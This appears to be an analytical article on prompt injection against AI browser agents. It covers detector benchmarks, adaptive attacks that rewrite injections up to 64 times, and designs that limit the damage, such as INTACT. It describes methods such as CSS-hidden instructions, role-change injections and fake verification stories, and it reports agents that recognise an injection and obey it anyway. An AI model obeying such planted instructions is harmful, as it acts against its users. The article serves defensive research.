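In December 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a model that searches web pages for injected instructions. According to New Indian, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wrote that it could scan a page's raw HTML before the user makes any request to Comet's assistant. Raw HTML includes text that CSS hides, so the scan would cover instructions hidden the way PromptFix hid them.

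The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports Perplexity's figure for BrowseSafe as a 91% detection rate, compared with 85% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but the accompanying chart labels the measure an F1 score. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so the 91% does not necessarily mean that 9% of attacks got through.

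Perplexity described BrowseSafe as "one layer" of its defences, according to TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*. Other layers include tight default limits on the agent's tools and user confirmation for sensitive actions, which Brave had recommended in August. In a blog post on Comet's defences, Evoke Security (2025) mentions sending emails, changing a calendar and placing orders, apparently as actions that need the user's approval. Downloading a file is not among these examples. It is unclear how consistently Comet asks for approval, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no such steps.

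OpenAI was more openly pessimistic. In its December 2025 post on hardening ChatGPT Atlas, which Iqbal quotes, it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their data theft attack on Atlas within about two months of that post. OpenAI still fixes individual flaws, as it did after LayerX's report.

### Injections from live websites

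In October 2026, Perplexity and researchers at Purdue and Rutgers universities published much fuller measurements. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics or writing styles attackers favour. In 32,187 pairs the injection came from a live website that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy but kept the injection word for word. The remaining pairs reuse injections from BrowseSafe.

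Fake verification requests, the category closest to a fake CAPTCHA, were among the types the researchers added to their classification because they saw them often on live sites. They make up only 788 of the attacked pages (2.0%), counting live-site and older BrowseSafe injections together. The most common type, at 25%, tries to give the agent a new role. Hidden text appears on 586 pages (1.5%), but attackers may hide their instructions more often than this, because the researchers moved any injection that did not show up in every version of the page, including a screenshot.

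These pages show that people plant instructions for AI agents on real websites, but not that any agent obeyed them. The collection was drawn from pages that the agent's own classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had flagged as suspicious, so it leaves out any attack that neither detected. Attacks like PromptFix, which use a plausible story without telltale phrases, are the most likely to be missing.

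Chen and colleagues tested how well 16 models could identify pages containing an injection. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, caught more than 95% of the attacks in HTML but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller detector that the researchers trained on the pairs, did better than both. On HTML, it classified 98.30% of pages correctly and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the harmless ones. It had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test pages.

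### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the pages in that test contained an attack. Attacks are far rarer on the open web, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads 100,000 pages and one in 1,000 contains an injection.

- With equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed. The detector passes 98.65% of clean pages, so it must catch 2 × 98.30 − 98.65 = 97.95% of attacks.
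- Of the 100 attacked pages, it flags about 98.
- Of the 99,900 clean pages, it flags 1.35%, or about 1,349.
- The false share of its alarms is 1,349 ÷ (1,349 + 98), or about 93%.

A stricter setting lowers the false-positive rate to 0.83%, but if one page in 1,000 contained an attack, about 90% of the alarms would still be false. The share would be higher if attacks were rarer.

The way Chen and colleagues built their collection suggests that this problem occurs in practice. The classifier in the deployed agent flagged about 603,000 pages. Three other models then reviewed these and a similar number of pages that matched the text patterns, and confirmed an injection on only 58,036 of the combined set. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would have failed the review. The review required four votes out of six, so it may have rejected some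 real attacks.

Most of the pages a browser flags will be harmless. Blocking them all will keep users from those harmless pages, and showing a warning instead will train users to ignore it.

### Models that recognise an attack and follow it

An agent's ability to recognise injections is not a reliable substitute for a separate detector, because the agent may still follow injections it can recognise. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out users' tasks on the attacked pages and compared their behaviour with their answers in the detection test. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.59%.

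The task instructions told the agents to finish every step without pausing for confirmation, which probably made them more compliant. The researchers also counted any movement towards the attacker's goal as compliance, even if the attack failed. But *ScamWorld* found the same gap between recognising ordinary scams and avoiding them. A detector that runs outside the agent and can withhold the page at least doesn't depend on the agent avoiding the attacks it recognises.

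### Attacks that adapt

The collected injections rarely worked when copied unchanged, reaching their goal in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues then simulated an adaptive attacker. After each failure, one model examined what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The attack counted as successful if any attempt reached its goal.

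PromptFix was meant to make an AI browser take an action rather than give a false answer, so the closest comparison is with attacks whose goal required the agent to change something in the test environment, which contained files, messages and tools. The table gives Chen and colleagues' attack success rates as a share of tasks.

| Model running the agent | Unchanged injection | Adapted, all goals | Adapted, goals that change something |
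|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The choice of model matters: adaptive attackers trying to trigger an action succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 less than a tenth as often as against Kimi K2. The low figures for unchanged injections are not very reassuring, because an attacker can test and revise a page on their own copy of the browser before a victim sees it. Guardio needed only four versions of its fake pet shop to get past Comet. However, none of the seven targets was a complete commercial browser, and the researchers did not run the adaptive attack on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

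The researchers repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each page. The detector blocked 94.53% of the original injections, but after 64 attempts the attack success rate was still 84.18%, compared with 93.55% without the detector. For goals that change something, the rate was 66.67% with the detector and 82.13% without. The detector helped more when attackers made fewer attempts. After eight attempts, the overall success rate was 60.35% with it and 78.91% without.

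The detector wrongly blocked 6.93% of clean pages and reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%. Users might not notice the attacks that got through, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also finished what the user had asked for.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Iqbal assumes that the model will follow some injected instructions and tries to limit their effects. His system, INTACT, records which party created or altered each element on a page. It then shows the model one element at a time and asks whether the user's task requires any action on it. The model never sees the other elements' text while it decides, so a note in one part of the page can't direct a click somewhere else. The harness carries out an action only if the element supports it, so a paragraph outside any link or button can't be clicked,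 regardless of its text. The harness asks the user before acting on anything a third party supplied, such as an advertisement or an embedded payment form.

Iqbal tested this in October 2026 on copies of 1,091 real web pages with inserted attacks. He told the model to obey injected instructions, to simulate an agent that an attacker had already compromised. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and each of those could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The comparison therefore measures how well the design limits the damage from a compromised agent, not how often such attacks work on an ordinary one.

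INTACT is slow. Its median planning time is 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, although Iqbal estimates that running more model calls in parallel would cut it to 12.5 seconds. When no attack was present, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no consent requests. An automated judge, using the same model as the planners, rated only the conventional plan as adequate in 40 tasks (3.7%).

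The design would not necessarily have stopped PromptFix, because Iqbal assumes an honest website with a hostile third party on it and excludes attackers who control the whole site. Guardio controlled its whole site, so the button was not third-party content and the rule about such content would not have triggered a request for consent.

Showing the model one element at a time might still have helped, since it would have decided about the button without seeing the story in the invisible text box. But an attacker could write the story on the button instead. Iqbal's results point to this weakness, since 101 of the 140 attacks that got past INTACT's planner led it to propose clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which by itself looked like the next step in a form. The consent request would have caught those clicks, but a click on a site the attacker owns would not trigger one.

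### Defences against each step of PromptFix

Guardio recommends checking the reputation of web addresses. This would have stopped Comet from opening the link in the fake doctor's message if a security service already knew the page was dangerous. But a new page has no reputation, and Google Safe Browsing missed both scam sites in Guardio's other tests. Attackers can also break into established websites that already have a good reputation, as they do to spread ClickFix. Checking that the link belongs to the user's actual doctor would be a stronger defence, but the agent would need to know the doctor's real web address from a source other than the message.

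Removing invisible elements before the AI reads the page would have been enough to stop PromptFix, but it does not stop instructions in plain view. A detector such as BrowseSafe-Guard covers both hidden and visible instructions, and would probably have caught a crude version of this text. The adaptive tests suggest that it would mostly delay an attacker willing to rewrite the text a few dozen times.

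Requiring the user to confirm every download would have interrupted the attack, however the agent interpreted the CAPTCHA. Ordinary browser code has to enforce this requirement, because hidden instructions could get the model to break a rule it interprets for itself, such as the rule about leaving CAPTCHAs to the user. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend requiring explicit user interaction for sensitive actions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* reports that LayerX recommends the same.

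A user asked to confirm the download might still approve it. The victim in Guardio's scenario was expecting blood test results, so a request to save a file would have seemed natural. The browser itself would need to show the file's type and the site's real address, because an agent explaining the request might pass on the deception, as Hossen's agents did.

**Receiving the file.** A sandbox keeps the downloaded file off the user's computer, although the agent can still be tricked into clicking. This happened in a ChatGPT test that Guardio described to The Hacker News for *Experts Find AI Browsers Can Be Tricked* (2025). Of the four defences, only sandboxing has a test result for PromptFix itself. It protects the computer only while the user leaves the file in the sandbox, and the user loses the convenience of an agent that works in their own browser.

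Guardio also recommends scanning downloads for malware, which could have helped on either product. Its demonstration provides no evidence either way, because the file was harmless and a scanner would not have been expected to block it.
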